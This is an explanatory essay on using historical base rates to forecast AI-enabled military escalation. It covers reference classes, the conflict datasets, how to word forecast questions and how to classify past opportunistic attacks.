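# Using historical base rates to forecast AI-enabled military escalation

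## Base rates, opportunistic attack and AI-enabled escalation

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases. Forecasters of elections, epidemics and wars commonly start from a base rate, then adjust it for the details of the present case. Military escalation, the movement of a dispute to a higher level of force (from threats to clashes to war), has a long enough history to supply base rates. AI-enabled escalation is escalation that AI made possible, faster or more likely, whether through weapons, advice to leaders, cyber operations or fear of a rival's AI lead. There is no list of past wars of this kind from which to calculate a base rate.

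So forecasters borrow rates from attacks on states busy with another war, preventive strikes, crises that turned into wars and incidents that machines caused, and then argue about how well those rates apply to AI-enabled escalation. Very little published work does this for AI and war specifically. Most of the tools come from psychology, and most of the cases come from the study of older wars.

### Inside view and outside view

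In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. In *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls asking everyone, about a year in, to write down privately how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others he could recall had taken seven to ten years. Minutes earlier, Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

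The other curriculum teams in this story are the reference class, the set of past cases from which a base rate comes. The 40% is a base rate of failure. The team took the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case itself, when it reasoned from the chapters it had written and its plan for the rest. Fox's recollection of the other teams supplied the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. Fox also judged the team slightly below average, so the right forecast was slightly worse than the average for the class. Kahneman calls the near-perfect match between that forecast and the eventual eight years a fluke and does not count it as evidence. He claims only that a well-chosen class indicates roughly where the answer lies.

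Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had come to this through experiments on how people ignore base rates. Their paper *On the Psychology of Prediction* argued that people predict by resemblance, with little regard for how common an outcome is. Ryan Beck, who coordinates forecasting programmes at the prediction platform Metaculus, describes one of the experiments in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* Participants read personality sketches of people from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or the reverse. They could give the right odds for a person drawn at random, but once they had a sketch, they mostly judged by how much the person sounded like an engineer.

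The corrective followed in a technical report that the Pentagon's research agency paid for. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed five steps: choose a reference class, find how outcomes vary within it, make an intuitive estimate of the present case, judge how predictable such cases are, and pull the estimate back towards the class average accordingly. A simple way to write the last step is

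corrected estimate = m + r(x − m)

where m is the class average, x the intuitive estimate, and r a number from 0 (impressions predict nothing) to 1 (impressions predict perfectly). Take the textbook team as an illustration. If finished projects averaged 8.5 years and the team's hunch was 2, then even a generous r of 0.5 gives 5.25 years, and that still ignores the 40% who never finished. Kahneman and Tversky were frank that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically. Their names for the two ways of thinking were the internal and the external approach. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, used the name "inside view" and traced over-optimistic forecasts to the habit of treating each problem as unique.

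The first large-scale tests on world politics came from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose group competed in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2010. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group, measured by the Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened). The first item on the training checklist was to find a comparison class, another name for a reference class. Forecasters who reported doing so more often were also more accurate, but this finding relied on self-reports. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) therefore built a text classifier to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties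 of Forecasting Rationales* reports that the best performers' explanations contained more of them.

One example is a 2019 forecasting question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017.

This is decent evidence that the habit helps, though neither result isolates its effect. The training taught several things at once, and good forecasters differ from bad ones in many other ways. The tournament questions also covered periods of only several weeks to about a year, and concerned events like missile tests and the appointment of prime ministers. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude reference class.

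Applied to war, the method looks like this. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's popular book with Dan Gardner, takes the chance of a Korean war killing more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. The Koreas last fought about 50 years ago, so the figure per decade should not exceed about 20%, and the forecaster adjusts from there. (The armistice was in 1953, so by 2016 the gap was really 63 years, and the same arithmetic gives 16%.)

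Beck cautions that a base rate for war is a sensible starting point but not necessarily the true probability, because wars don't result from random draws. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. But if North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of past years, the chance of a test next year isn't necessarily 5%, because a government decides whether to test.

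### The reference-class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and those classes have different base rates. The logician John Venn described this reference-class problem as early as 1876, in a passage that Beck quotes. Venn saw that a narrower class resembles the present case more closely, but a class that is too narrow contains too few cases to give a reliable rate. Kahneman and Tversky found the same trade-off in predicting a book's sales. Other books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new book may fall outside anything that author has done before. The class of all hardcover novels provides reliable statistics, but the books in it vary widely.

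The choice of reference class can change the estimate considerably. Beck gives the example of estimating, early in the pandemic, the chance of US inflation above 5% in a given year. It had happened in 15 of the previous 73 years, or about 20%, but in none of the previous 30, though Beck warns that a base rate of zero is rarely sensible. Inflation then surged, and Beck admits that he missed it because he had stuck too closely to base rates. His test for departing from a base rate is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. AI may well be such a change for war, but we can't tell from the old rates whether it is.

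Suppose a nuclear-armed state is considering a strike on a rival's data centres while the rival fights a war elsewhere. The case belongs to three reference classes: attacks on states already at war, preventive strikes on dangerous technology, and crises between nuclear powers. There is no reason to expect these classes to have the same base rate.

One objection is that such a case has no precedent. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some problems, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000, are essentially unique and leave the expert with only the particulars. They also offered a partial solution, which is to restate the quantity being forecast. Development projects in different technologies, for example, are hard to compare by cost but much easier to compare by percentage overrun. Similarly, a forecaster who finds no precedents for "will AI start a war between these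 two states?" can ask "will a crisis between two armed rivals turn into war?", which has many. The restated question leaves AI out, so the forecaster has to account for its effect by judgment.

### Opportunistic, preventive and preemptive attack

Of the reference classes that forecasters borrow, attacks on a distracted rival need the most careful definition. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, convened a task force on the subject in 2023. The task force's report, *Understanding Opportunistic Aggression in the Twenty-First Century* (Allison 2024), defines opportunistic aggression as a state's use of military force against America or an American ally while they are already fighting another conflict. The definition excludes economic moves and anything else short of an attack, which the task force places under "opportunism", a broader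 category that it sets aside.

This definition concerns only the United States and its allies, so it excludes most of history, including clear cases such as Italy's declaration of war on France in June 1940, when German troops were days from Paris. It also requires only that the attack come *while* the target is fighting. For forecasting, an opportunistic attack needs to be one that a state begins *because* the target, or its protector (the state that others expect to defend it), is already engaged elsewhere. Timing is much easier to observe than motive, but a count based on timing alone will include attacks that would have happened anyway.

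RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, explains two other kinds of attack that can look opportunistic from outside. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attack is a response to a slower danger, usually that a rival will grow stronger, and the attacker would rather fight now than later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 for that reason. An opportunistic attacker needs neither fear and acts because the target cannot defend itself properly this month but perhaps could next year.

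Writers use these labels inconsistently. RAND notes that the 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for striking first in a variety of circumstances, a much broader meaning than scholars give the word. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, uses "opportunistic war" differently, to mean a war that a state starts because whoever strikes first will win. An attack can also have several motives. A state that feared a rival's weapons programme might wait until the rival was busy before bombing it. That attack would belong to two classes, and adding their rates together would count it twice.

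### Four ways AI could enter a crisis

AI could affect a military crisis in at least four ways, and forecasters need a different part of the historical record for each. These categories are for convenience, and a real crisis could involve all of them.

The most visible route to escalation is faster weapons. CSIS's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025; republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025) describes how automatic target recognition and bulk data processing let Israel carry out orders of magnitude more strikes in Gaza and Lebanon than it otherwise could have. It also says AI is changing tactical and even operational decisions, which affects how much of the fighting humans control. The nearest past cases are incidents that machines caused, such as false alarms in warning systems or automated defences that fired on the wrong target. Preemptive attacks are also relevant, since speed appears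 to reward whoever moves first. But RAND calls preemptive attacks quite rare, and Van Evera thinks real first-move advantages are rare too, although states often imagine them.

Machine advice to leaders is harder to match with a precedent. The best available reference class is probably crises in general, and the base rate is the share of them that became wars. Van Evera's notes suggest looking for false optimism in those crises, because many wars began with it, as when Saddam Hussein misjudged American power and will in 1990–91. An AI adviser could increase that optimism or reduce it. The record of human misjudgment gives a rate for crises without such an adviser, but it doesn't show which effect the adviser would have.

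For cyber operations, the forecaster would look at earlier intrusions and sabotage between rivals and ask how often the victim responded with military force. These operations are hard to classify under the CSIS definition. Stealing data from a state at war is presumably only opportunism, while shutting down its air defences looks much more like an attack, and the count will depend on where the forecaster separates the two.

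A state that fears a rival's AI lead might attack preventively, and the obvious model is Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, builds on this fear. Leaders can fear a lead that does not exist. Van Evera describes windows of opportunity and vulnerability, the shifts in relative power that tempt states into preventive war, as "common in perception, rare in reality". If he is right, a forecaster has to estimate what leaders will believe about AI, which may have little to do with what AI can do.

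### Why distraction might matter more, or less, with AI

A state is distracted when its forces or leaders are committed to another war or crisis. CSIS ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and Allison cites them to show that the United States would probably use up its long-range precision munitions in less than a week. Russia, or any other adversary, would then face a much weaker opponent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) analysed the gaps that would open in European defences if a Taiwan crisis drew American forces to the Pacific. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) calls the alignment of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran "uniquely dangerous". That may be true, but Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to neglect the record of past cases when they see a situation as unique. That record includes opportunities that nobody took. For example,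 China did not attack Taiwan during the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

According to the task force, attackers are tempted when they perceive a change in American and allied capability, will or alliance strength, or when Washington fails to signal the consequences of a second attack. These all depend on the attacker's beliefs, which AI could affect. Allison observes that a state can look vulnerable even while it is winning if it has used up its best munitions. An army that uses AI to find targets many times faster may also run out of munitions faster. AI could also help a rival search satellite images and shipping data for signs of such a shortage.

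AI could also help deter opportunistic attacks. The 2022 US defence strategy proposed to deter a second attacker partly with capabilities that the main war would not fully occupy, such as cyber and space. AI should strengthen some of these, and software can be used in another region without being shipped there. Cheap autonomous weapons might also let a state already at war hold a second front with few troops. That state would then be less vulnerable than the absence of its ships suggests, though a rival who underestimated these capabilities might still attack.

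Nobody has measured the size of any of these proposed effects. A forecaster who raises the historical rate of opportunistic attack because of AI is therefore betting that the depletion and the better spying outweigh the new defences, at least as judged by the state deciding whether to attack.

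## Writing a forecast question that past events can answer

A usable forecast question names the states involved, a threshold of force, a deadline and a source that settles it. If the forecaster wants a base rate, the threshold also has to match something researchers have already counted. "AI will cause a military crisis" is too vague to use. Two people could look back on the same decade and disagree about whether it had come true, because they might have different ideas of what a crisis is or what counts as AI causing one. Neither could work out how often it had happened before.

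### What the datasets count

The Correlates of War Project has the strictest threshold of the main datasets. As Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War*, a war needs sustained combat between organised armed forces and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Only military deaths count, and a massacre of disarmed prisoners isn't a war. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014) checked the project's 95 wars between states against the project's own criteria. They concluded that more than 30% needed a correction to at least one basic entry, such as who took part or who started the war, which matters for any count of attackers.

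The project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* has a much lower threshold. It covers threats, displays and uses of force by one state against another from 1816 to 2014, so a mobilisation can qualify even if nobody fires. Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller consider the older records so unreliable that they recoded them as "militarized interstate confrontations". Their *Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023) gives the example of Germany and Belgium in 1939–40, whose clashes appear in the original data both as a separate dispute and as part of the Second World War. The Correlates of War Project reported in 2007 that it had changed 74 of nearly 150 disputes that other scholars had queried. It attributed most of the remaining complaints to misread coding rules.

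In the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data, a state is in crisis when its top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*). For example, a crisis began for Turkey in November 1963 when the president of Cyprus proposed changes to the Cypriot constitution. The ICB Project's *Version 16* lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, or 1,131 if the forecaster counts each state's involvement separately.

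The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The counts below come from *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) and use its minimum estimates of deaths. Each yearly average is the count divided by 199, the number of years from 1816 to 2014.

| Threshold | Confrontations worldwide | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any threat, display or use of force | 1,881 | 9.5 |
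| Use of force, including war | 1,228 | 6.2 |
| At least one military death | 578 | 2.9 |
| More than 25 military deaths | 238 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 or more military deaths | 79 | 0.4 |

The rate falls by a factor of 24 from the top row to the bottom. With maximum estimates of deaths, 99 confrontations reach 1,000 rather than 79. Deaths are still a safer threshold than the labels "threat", "display" and "use", because Gibler and Miller warn researchers not to treat those labels as a ranking. (The chance that a crisis already under way becomes a war is a different quantity, with crises in the denominator instead of years.)

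These averages also combine periods with very different rates. Half of the confrontations began in 1974 or later, so there have been roughly 23 a year since then, compared with 6 a year before. The growing number of states presumably explains much of the increase, but the 199-year average is still a poor estimate for either period.

For a question about two particular states, the natural unit is the dyad-year, one pair of states observed for one year. Gibler and Miller's *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation Truly Dyadic, Dyad-Year (MIC-TDD) Data* (2023) lists 51 confrontation-years for the United States and China. Dividing such a figure by the number of years the two states have coexisted can overstate the share of years with a confrontation, because two confrontations in the same year apparently count twice. Syria and Israel, for example, have 75 confrontation-years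 in only 65 calendar years. They had at least one confrontation in 47 of those 65 years, or 72%.

Counting individual events makes this problem much worse. Gibler and Miller's *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Data Set* (2023) breaks the same history into about 28,000 events, and Britain and Germany account for 4,468 of them. Those are mostly battles and attacks within the world wars, so they shouldn't be counted as independent occasions on which a war might have started.

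None of these datasets is likely to be updated in time to settle a question about 2030. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data* covers wars between states only up to 2007. The disputes data stop at 2014, and the article on their last four years, Palmer, McManus and colleagues' *The MID5 Dataset, 2011–2014* (2022), appeared in a journal issue eight years later. So forecasters can take the definition and the base rate from a dataset, but they need official statements or news reports to settle the question. A threshold of 1,000 deaths also works poorly with a fixed deadline, since a war that starts in November may not reach it by the end of December.

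### Three meanings of "AI-enabled"

Suppose a targeting system identifies a radar site, a commander orders a strike on it, and two states mobilise. Calling this crisis "AI-enabled" could mean that somebody used AI, that AI contributed to the crisis, or that the crisis would not have happened without it.

Public evidence, such as an army's announcement or logs published by an inquiry, can often show that somebody used AI. To show that AI contributed to the crisis, investigators would have to know how much weight the commander gave the system's recommendation, and the people who know may have good reasons to keep quiet. To show that the crisis would not have happened without AI, they would have to know what the commander would have done with a human analyst's report instead, which even complete records of the decision might not reveal.

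It can also be hard to establish whether a military uses AI, especially in its nuclear forces. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era* (Mennesson and Harjani 2025) finds that Washington and Beijing both remain opaque about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings and orders. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) had to rely on technical journals, media and industry reports to compare China, India and the United States because official sources were unclear.

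Asking only whether AI was used has two other drawbacks. Armies are adopting AI so widely that "somebody used AI" may soon be true of almost every crisis, so the question has to specify what the AI did, such as selecting a target or raising an alarm. Asking about use also misses preventive attacks by a state that fears a rival's AI lead, since the attacker might use no AI at all. A question about attacks on data centres would cover such attacks better.

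A proxy question is about an observable event that stands in for something harder to observe. In November 2021 Metaculus opened *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions…*, which concerned whether the Pentagon's review would reserve the authorisation of nuclear weapons for humans. Forecasters gave it a 78% chance, and it resolved "yes" in October 2022. Anyone could check the answer by reading the review. But a written commitment to human control is only indirect evidence of how officers would use AI in a crisis, and the forecaster has to judge how good that evidence is.

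### The 2022 forecasts on AI and nuclear weapons

The closest published set of questions on this subject dates from September 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy institute, worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to find where confidence-building measures might reduce the risk between the United States and China. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports the median forecasts of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, a team with track records in the top 2% on the platform. Most questions had a horizon of about five years.

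| Group | Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI–nuclear integration | US puts a neural network in NC3 by 2028, and this is public by 2038 | 20% |
| | China does the same | 15% |
| | US fields an armed uncrewed naval vehicle | September 2025 |
| | China does the same | May 2026 |
| | China's share of high-impact AI publications in 2027 | 30% |
| US–China tensions | Chinese military action in contested territory with five or more deaths, before 2028 | 27% |
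| | US–China air or maritime incident with military casualties, before 2028 | 19% |
| Nuclear use | China abandons its "no first use" policy by 2028 | 5% |
| | Chinese nuclear test detonation by 2028 | 8% |

The forecasters thought China more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks in NC3, but China has the lower probability in the table because the question also required public evidence. One forecaster put American adoption at 60%, with a 35% chance that it would become public, for a combined probability of 21%. The same person's figures for China were 70% and 15%, or about 10% combined. Someone who read the medians as the chance of adoption would wrongly conclude that the forecasters thought the United States more likely to adopt.

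Wehsener and colleagues worded their questions carefully. A neural network had to be an "essential component" of a listed function, such as selecting targets or removing noise from signals, and its use in war games did not count. The question on contested territory was still hard to apply to past events. Forecasters began with a base rate from China's earlier border fights, then argued at length over whether to include the 2020 Galwan Valley clash with India, because nobody could establish from public information whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control. If the question writer can't tell whether a well-known past case qualifies, the base rate is uncertain even before forecasters adjust it.

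Because the question requires military casualties, the measured rate of deadly incidents could fall even while two states fought more often with uncrewed weapons. The forecasters noted that the growing use of drones lowered the chance of a qualifying incident, since shooting one down kills nobody.

The forecasters estimated AI adoption and military clashes separately, and none of the questions was about whether AI would cause an escalation. The 19% forecast for a US–China incident covers incidents from any cause.

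There appears to be no public record of how any of these questions resolved. Most run until 2028, so they can't yet resolve "no". The median dates for armed naval vehicles have passed, but forecasters thought the event only as likely as not to happen by then. The neural-network question may be the closest to "yes". Participants in Federation of American Scientists workshops broadly agreed that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing (FAS 2025). That doesn't settle the question, because the AI may not be a neural network and the findings don't establish that it was an essential component.

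### Comparable questions in 2026

Questions about lethal clashes are easy to find, but they mostly leave AI out. In January 2026 the forecasting site Good Judgment Open posted *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces, militia…* about India and China. One death among either side's military, militia or police is enough for a yes, and both the confrontation and the death must happen before 1 January 2027. The site's question on Taiwan and China (2025), which closed on 1 October 2026, required two deaths. If it was unclear whether those involved belonged to a state's forces, an accusation by any UN member other than China would suffice.

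Metaculus has several questions on war between the United States and China, and they show how much wording can matter. In November 2025, the question by the users MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) had a forecast of 15% for a war before 2035. Another question listed beside it, on war before 2050, also had a forecast of 15%. The two figures are inconsistent unless forecasters saw no risk in the extra 15 years, and the most likely reason is that different people answered. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China…* had a forecast of 44.5% for at least 100 deaths before 2050. Some of the gap between 15% and 44.5% must come from the lower threshold, though the dates and the forecasters differ too.

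One Metaculus question that does involve AI, by the user will_aldred (2024), concerns nuclear deterrence five years after artificial general intelligence arrives. Somebody will have to decide when it has arrived before the five years can begin, and neither its arrival nor the later outcome for deterrence has a historical base rate.

### Rewriting a bad question

Take "Will AI cause a military crisis between the United States and China by 2030?"

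The first word to replace is "crisis". Under the ICB definition, a crisis depends on what leaders perceive, and outsiders might wait years for researchers to decide whether one occurred. A death is easier to verify, so the question becomes "Will AI cause a clash between American and Chinese forces that kills someone by 2030?"

"Forces" and "someone" still need definitions. Good Judgment Open includes militia and law enforcement, which makes sense for China because it uses such forces at sea. But Gibler and Miller's estimates cover only military deaths, so a question that included coast guards would need a new count of past cases. Limiting the question to the armed forces keeps the existing record usable but would miss a fatal clash between coast guards.

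The writer should then test the wording on a past case. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The question could work whether it includes or excludes this collision, but the writer has to decide before forecasting starts and apply the same rule to the historical count.

"By 2030" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, so the question needs exact dates. It also needs a source, and a rule for what happens if the two governments disagree. Finally, "AI will cause" has to go, and a follow-up question about a specific, documented use of AI can replace it. The result is a pair:

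> Will a confrontation between the armed forces of the United States and China kill at least one member of either force between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030? The confrontation and the death must both occur in that period. Collisions during an interception count, but other accidents do not. The question is settled if both governments acknowledge what happened. If they disagree or stay silent, matching reports from Reuters and the Associated Press by 31 March 2031 settle it.

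> If so, will either government or an official inquiry state publicly by 31 December 2035 that an AI system selected a target, controlled a weapon or vehicle, or issued a threat warning during the confrontation?

The second question's later deadline follows the IST exercise, which allowed ten years for secrets to come out. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of the clash at 10%, the chance of AI use if the clash happens at 60%, and the chance of public confirmation if AI is used at 35%. The chance of "yes" to both questions is then 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.35, or about 2%. Only the first of these three estimates can come from the historical datasets.

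## Counting attacks on rivals already at war

No dataset records whether a state attacked *because* its target, or the target's protector, was busy with another war. But a forecaster can compare how often attacks begin against states distracted in this way with how often they begin against similar states that are not. If distraction makes attacks more likely, the first rate should be higher.

The forecaster should write the counting rule before looking at any cases. Most people who study this subject already have a few famous attacks in mind, and they can easily adjust a definition until it includes them.

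### Choosing the rule

The rule has to specify which pairs of states to observe. Including thousands of pairs that are very unlikely to fight, such as Bolivia and Nepal, would push any rate towards zero. *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz, 2008), a study of how civil wars lead to disputes between states, covers only pairs that share a border or include a major power. That still includes pairs that are not rivals, such as France and Belgium. A stricter test would require an open territorial claim, or at least two militarised disputes in the previous 20 years. The forecaster has to apply the test to each year using only what had happened by then, because rivals chosen with hindsight tend to be the pairs that fought, which makes attacks look more common than they were.

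The threshold for distraction matters even more. Gleditsch and colleagues tried three lists of civil wars. With the Correlates of War list, which requires 1,000 deaths over a conflict, 19.3% of disputes since 1945 coincided with a civil war in at least one of the states involved. With the Uppsala list, which requires only 25 deaths in a year, 51.9% did. Someone who believed that attackers exploit civil wars could cite either a fifth or a half of all disputes as evidence, and neither figure would mean much without knowing how common civil wars were. (They affected 7.7% of state-years on the stricter list and 15.5% on the looser one.)

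One military death is a sensible minimum for counting an attack, since it matches the historical counts and forecast questions already discussed. A rate that includes threats and shows of force is little help in estimating the chance of an invasion.

Timing makes these attacks hard to count. In *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry*, a study of when weaker states challenge the United States, Kim and James (2016) cite the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973 as an example of exploiting America's troubles in Vietnam. The last American combat troops had left Vietnam that March. A rule that required the distraction to be ongoing would exclude this case, while one that allowed a year's grace would include it along with many coincidences. Data recorded by calendar year can also make an attack in January appear to exploit a war that began in December of the same year. Gleditsch and colleagues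 dealt with this by matching each year's disputes to the previous year's civil wars. Their method misses disputes in a civil war's first year and wrongly includes some from the year after it ended, though they got almost the same results when they matched disputes to civil wars in the same year.

The forecaster also has to decide whether to count states that join a war already under way. Gleditsch and colleagues reasonably excluded them, because wars may spread differently from how they start. But opportunistic states often attack by joining an existing war. Japan declared war on Germany in August 1914 and besieged the German port of Tsingtao in China while the German army was fighting in Europe. A count of opportunistic attacks should include joiners if they attack the distracted state.

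The count needs to distinguish opportunistic attacks from attacks that several states plan together. Costlow (2025), in *Deterring the New Pacing Threats*, separates opportunistic aggression from coordinated aggression, in which two states strike different American allies at the same time. In 1956, Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France began bombing two days later. The three governments had secretly agreed on this sequence, but someone looking only at the dates would think Britain and France were taking advantage of a country already at war.

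A rule that follows from all this might read:

> The count covers each pair of possible attacker and target in every year when they had an open territorial claim or at least two militarised disputes in the previous 20 years. A target counts as distracted while it is fighting another war of at least 1,000 battle deaths. A separate variable records whether a state expected to defend the target is fighting such a war. An attack counts if, during the target's other war, the attacker used force first and killed at least one member of the target's military. States that planned an attack together count as one attacker, and their joint war does not count as a distraction.

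The 20 years and the two disputes are arbitrary, so the forecaster should check whether other values change the answer. Civil wars, crises and disasters belong in separate columns, because attackers may find them more or less tempting than a foreign war.

### Distracted targets and distracted protectors

An attacker can see directly how a war weakens its target, because the troops who would have guarded the border are somewhere else. If only the target's protector is at war, the target keeps its full strength, and the attacker is betting that help will come late, in smaller quantities, or not at all. Because these are different calculations, there is no reason to expect the same rate of attack in both cases.

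A forecast about Taiwan needs the rate at which states are attacked while their protector is fighting elsewhere. Taiwan is at peace, but an American war in Europe or the Middle East might tempt China to attack it. Evidence that states in civil wars are attacked more often is at best indirect evidence about that risk.

Distracted protectors are also harder to count. Only targets that have a protector belong in the class, so the forecaster first needs a list of protectors. Defence treaties are the obvious source, but the United States has had no defence treaty with Taiwan since 1980, so a list of treaties would leave out the case the forecaster wants to predict. Including informal commitments would fix this, but historians often judge how serious such a commitment was by whether the protector honoured it, so the forecaster should rely on what officials said before the attack.

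Protectors also differ in how much a war distracts them. A superpower can fight a small war with forces it would never have sent to the second theatre. Kim and James tried to capture this with functional power parity, which is the American share of world military capability minus the shares of its wartime opponent and the possible challenger. The measure is crude, because the fighting might be light even against a strong opponent, but it at least distinguishes a war with China from a war with Panama.

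### Seven candidate attacks

The attacks below often come up as examples of opportunism, or plausibly could. The codings apply the rule above and are illustrative.

| Attack | Who was distracted, and by what | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Balkan League on the Ottoman Empire, 1912 | Target, by a war with Italy | Yes, narrowly |
| Japan in Southeast Asia, 1940–41 | Target or protector, by the war in Europe | Yes for 1941; 1940 is doubtful |
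| Soviet Union in Hungary, 1956 | Western powers, by Suez | No |
| China on India, 1962 | United States, by the Cuban missile crisis | No |
| Somalia on Ethiopia, 1977 | Target, by revolution and insurgency | Only in the civil-war column |
| Iraq on Iran, 1980 | Target, by revolution and insurgency | Only in the civil-war column |
| Azerbaijan in Nagorno-Karabakh, 2023 | Protector, by the war in Ukraine | Yes, if the target need not be a recognised state |

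Italy attacked Ottoman Libya in September 1911. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro formed their alliance the following year, while that war continued. Montenegro declared war on the Ottomans on 8 October 1912, and the other three entered at almost the same time as the Ottomans signed a peace with Italy on 18 October. A strict count of attacks on rivals already at war would therefore include Montenegro and perhaps none of the others, although the four had planned the war together. Historians disagree about how much the Italian war mattered compared with a revolt in Albania, political turmoil in Constantinople and decades-old Balkan ambitions in Macedonia.

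Japan moved troops into northern Indochina in September 1940, three months after France surrendered to Germany. The rule has trouble with this case because France was no longer fighting, though its defeat had left it helpless. The attacks of December 1941 on British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies fit better. Britain counts as the target if the forecaster treats Malaya as British territory, and as the protector if the forecaster treats it as a place Britain defended. Historians mainly dispute Japan's motive. The European war offered Japan an opportunity, but the American oil embargo of summer 1941 also convinced many Japanese leaders that waiting would weaken them, which is a preventive motive. At the same time, Japan also attacked the United States, which was not at war with anyone.

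The Suez war may have contributed to the Soviet attack on Hungary in 1956 by making Soviet leaders fear humiliation, rather than by giving them an opportunity. They appeared ready to withdraw on 30 October, changed their minds on the 31st, as Britain and France went into action against Egypt, and sent in overwhelming force on 4 November. Notes of their meetings suggest Khrushchev worried that a retreat from Hungary would look like weakness on top of a defeat for his Egyptian friends. Opportunity is a weaker explanation because Soviet troops had already intervened in Budapest on 24 October, before the Suez war began, and no Western state had promised to defend Hungary, so there was no protector to distract.

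China's offensive against India began on 20 October 1962, two days before President Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Some writers suspect that Beijing knew about the missiles in advance. Others regard the overlap as a coincidence and attribute the offensive to the border dispute, in which India had been setting up posts in territory that both sides claimed. The rule excludes the case because India was non-aligned and had no American guarantee, and because the missile crisis wasn't a war.

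Somalia had long claimed the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia with a largely Somali population. It invaded in July 1977, when Ethiopia's new revolutionary government was fighting separatists in Eritrea and killing its opponents in the capital. Somalia had also supported guerrillas inside the Ogaden, and historians disagree about when its regular troops joined them. This disagreement affects how the war is classified as well as when it began. Gleditsch and colleagues distinguish an outsider that exploits a civil war to pursue an unrelated quarrel from one that intervenes to help the rebels win, and Somalia was arguably doing both.

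Gleditsch and colleagues interpret Iraq's invasion of Iran as opportunistic. The two countries had quarrelled for years over the Shatt al-Arab waterway, and the Iranian revolution weakened Iran enough for Iraq to attack. The competing explanation is that Saddam Hussein feared the revolution would spread to Iraq's own Shia majority. Both could easily be true. He may have wanted a war because he feared the revolution, and started it in September 1980 because Iran was in disarray.

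Azerbaijan's September 2023 attack on Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region, looks most like a Taiwan scenario. Russia had about 2,000 peacekeepers there and was in the second year of its full-scale war in Ukraine. The fighting lasted about a day, and nearly the whole Armenian population then fled. Analysts disagree about whether Russia couldn't help them or chose not to because its relations with Armenia's government had soured. Azerbaijan had also won a much larger war over the same territory in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it was willing to attack even when Russia wasn't distracted by that war. Other states regard Nagorno-Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan, so a dataset of conflicts between states would probably omit the case.

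Of the seven, then, only Azerbaijan and (on one reading) Japan involve a distracted protector.

### From a list to a rate

Even a perfect list of opportunistic attacks would not give their probability, because it would leave out every year in which a state was distracted and its rivals did not attack. *Endogenous Information and Inter-state War Expansion* (Liebel 2012) describes one such case from 1866. France and Russia both had strong reasons to fear a more powerful Prussia, and Prussia's army was fighting Austria, but both stayed out of the war. The list would also leave out that the Soviet Union did not attack Europe during the Korean War or Berlin during the Cuban missile crisis, and that China has not attacked Taiwan since 2022.

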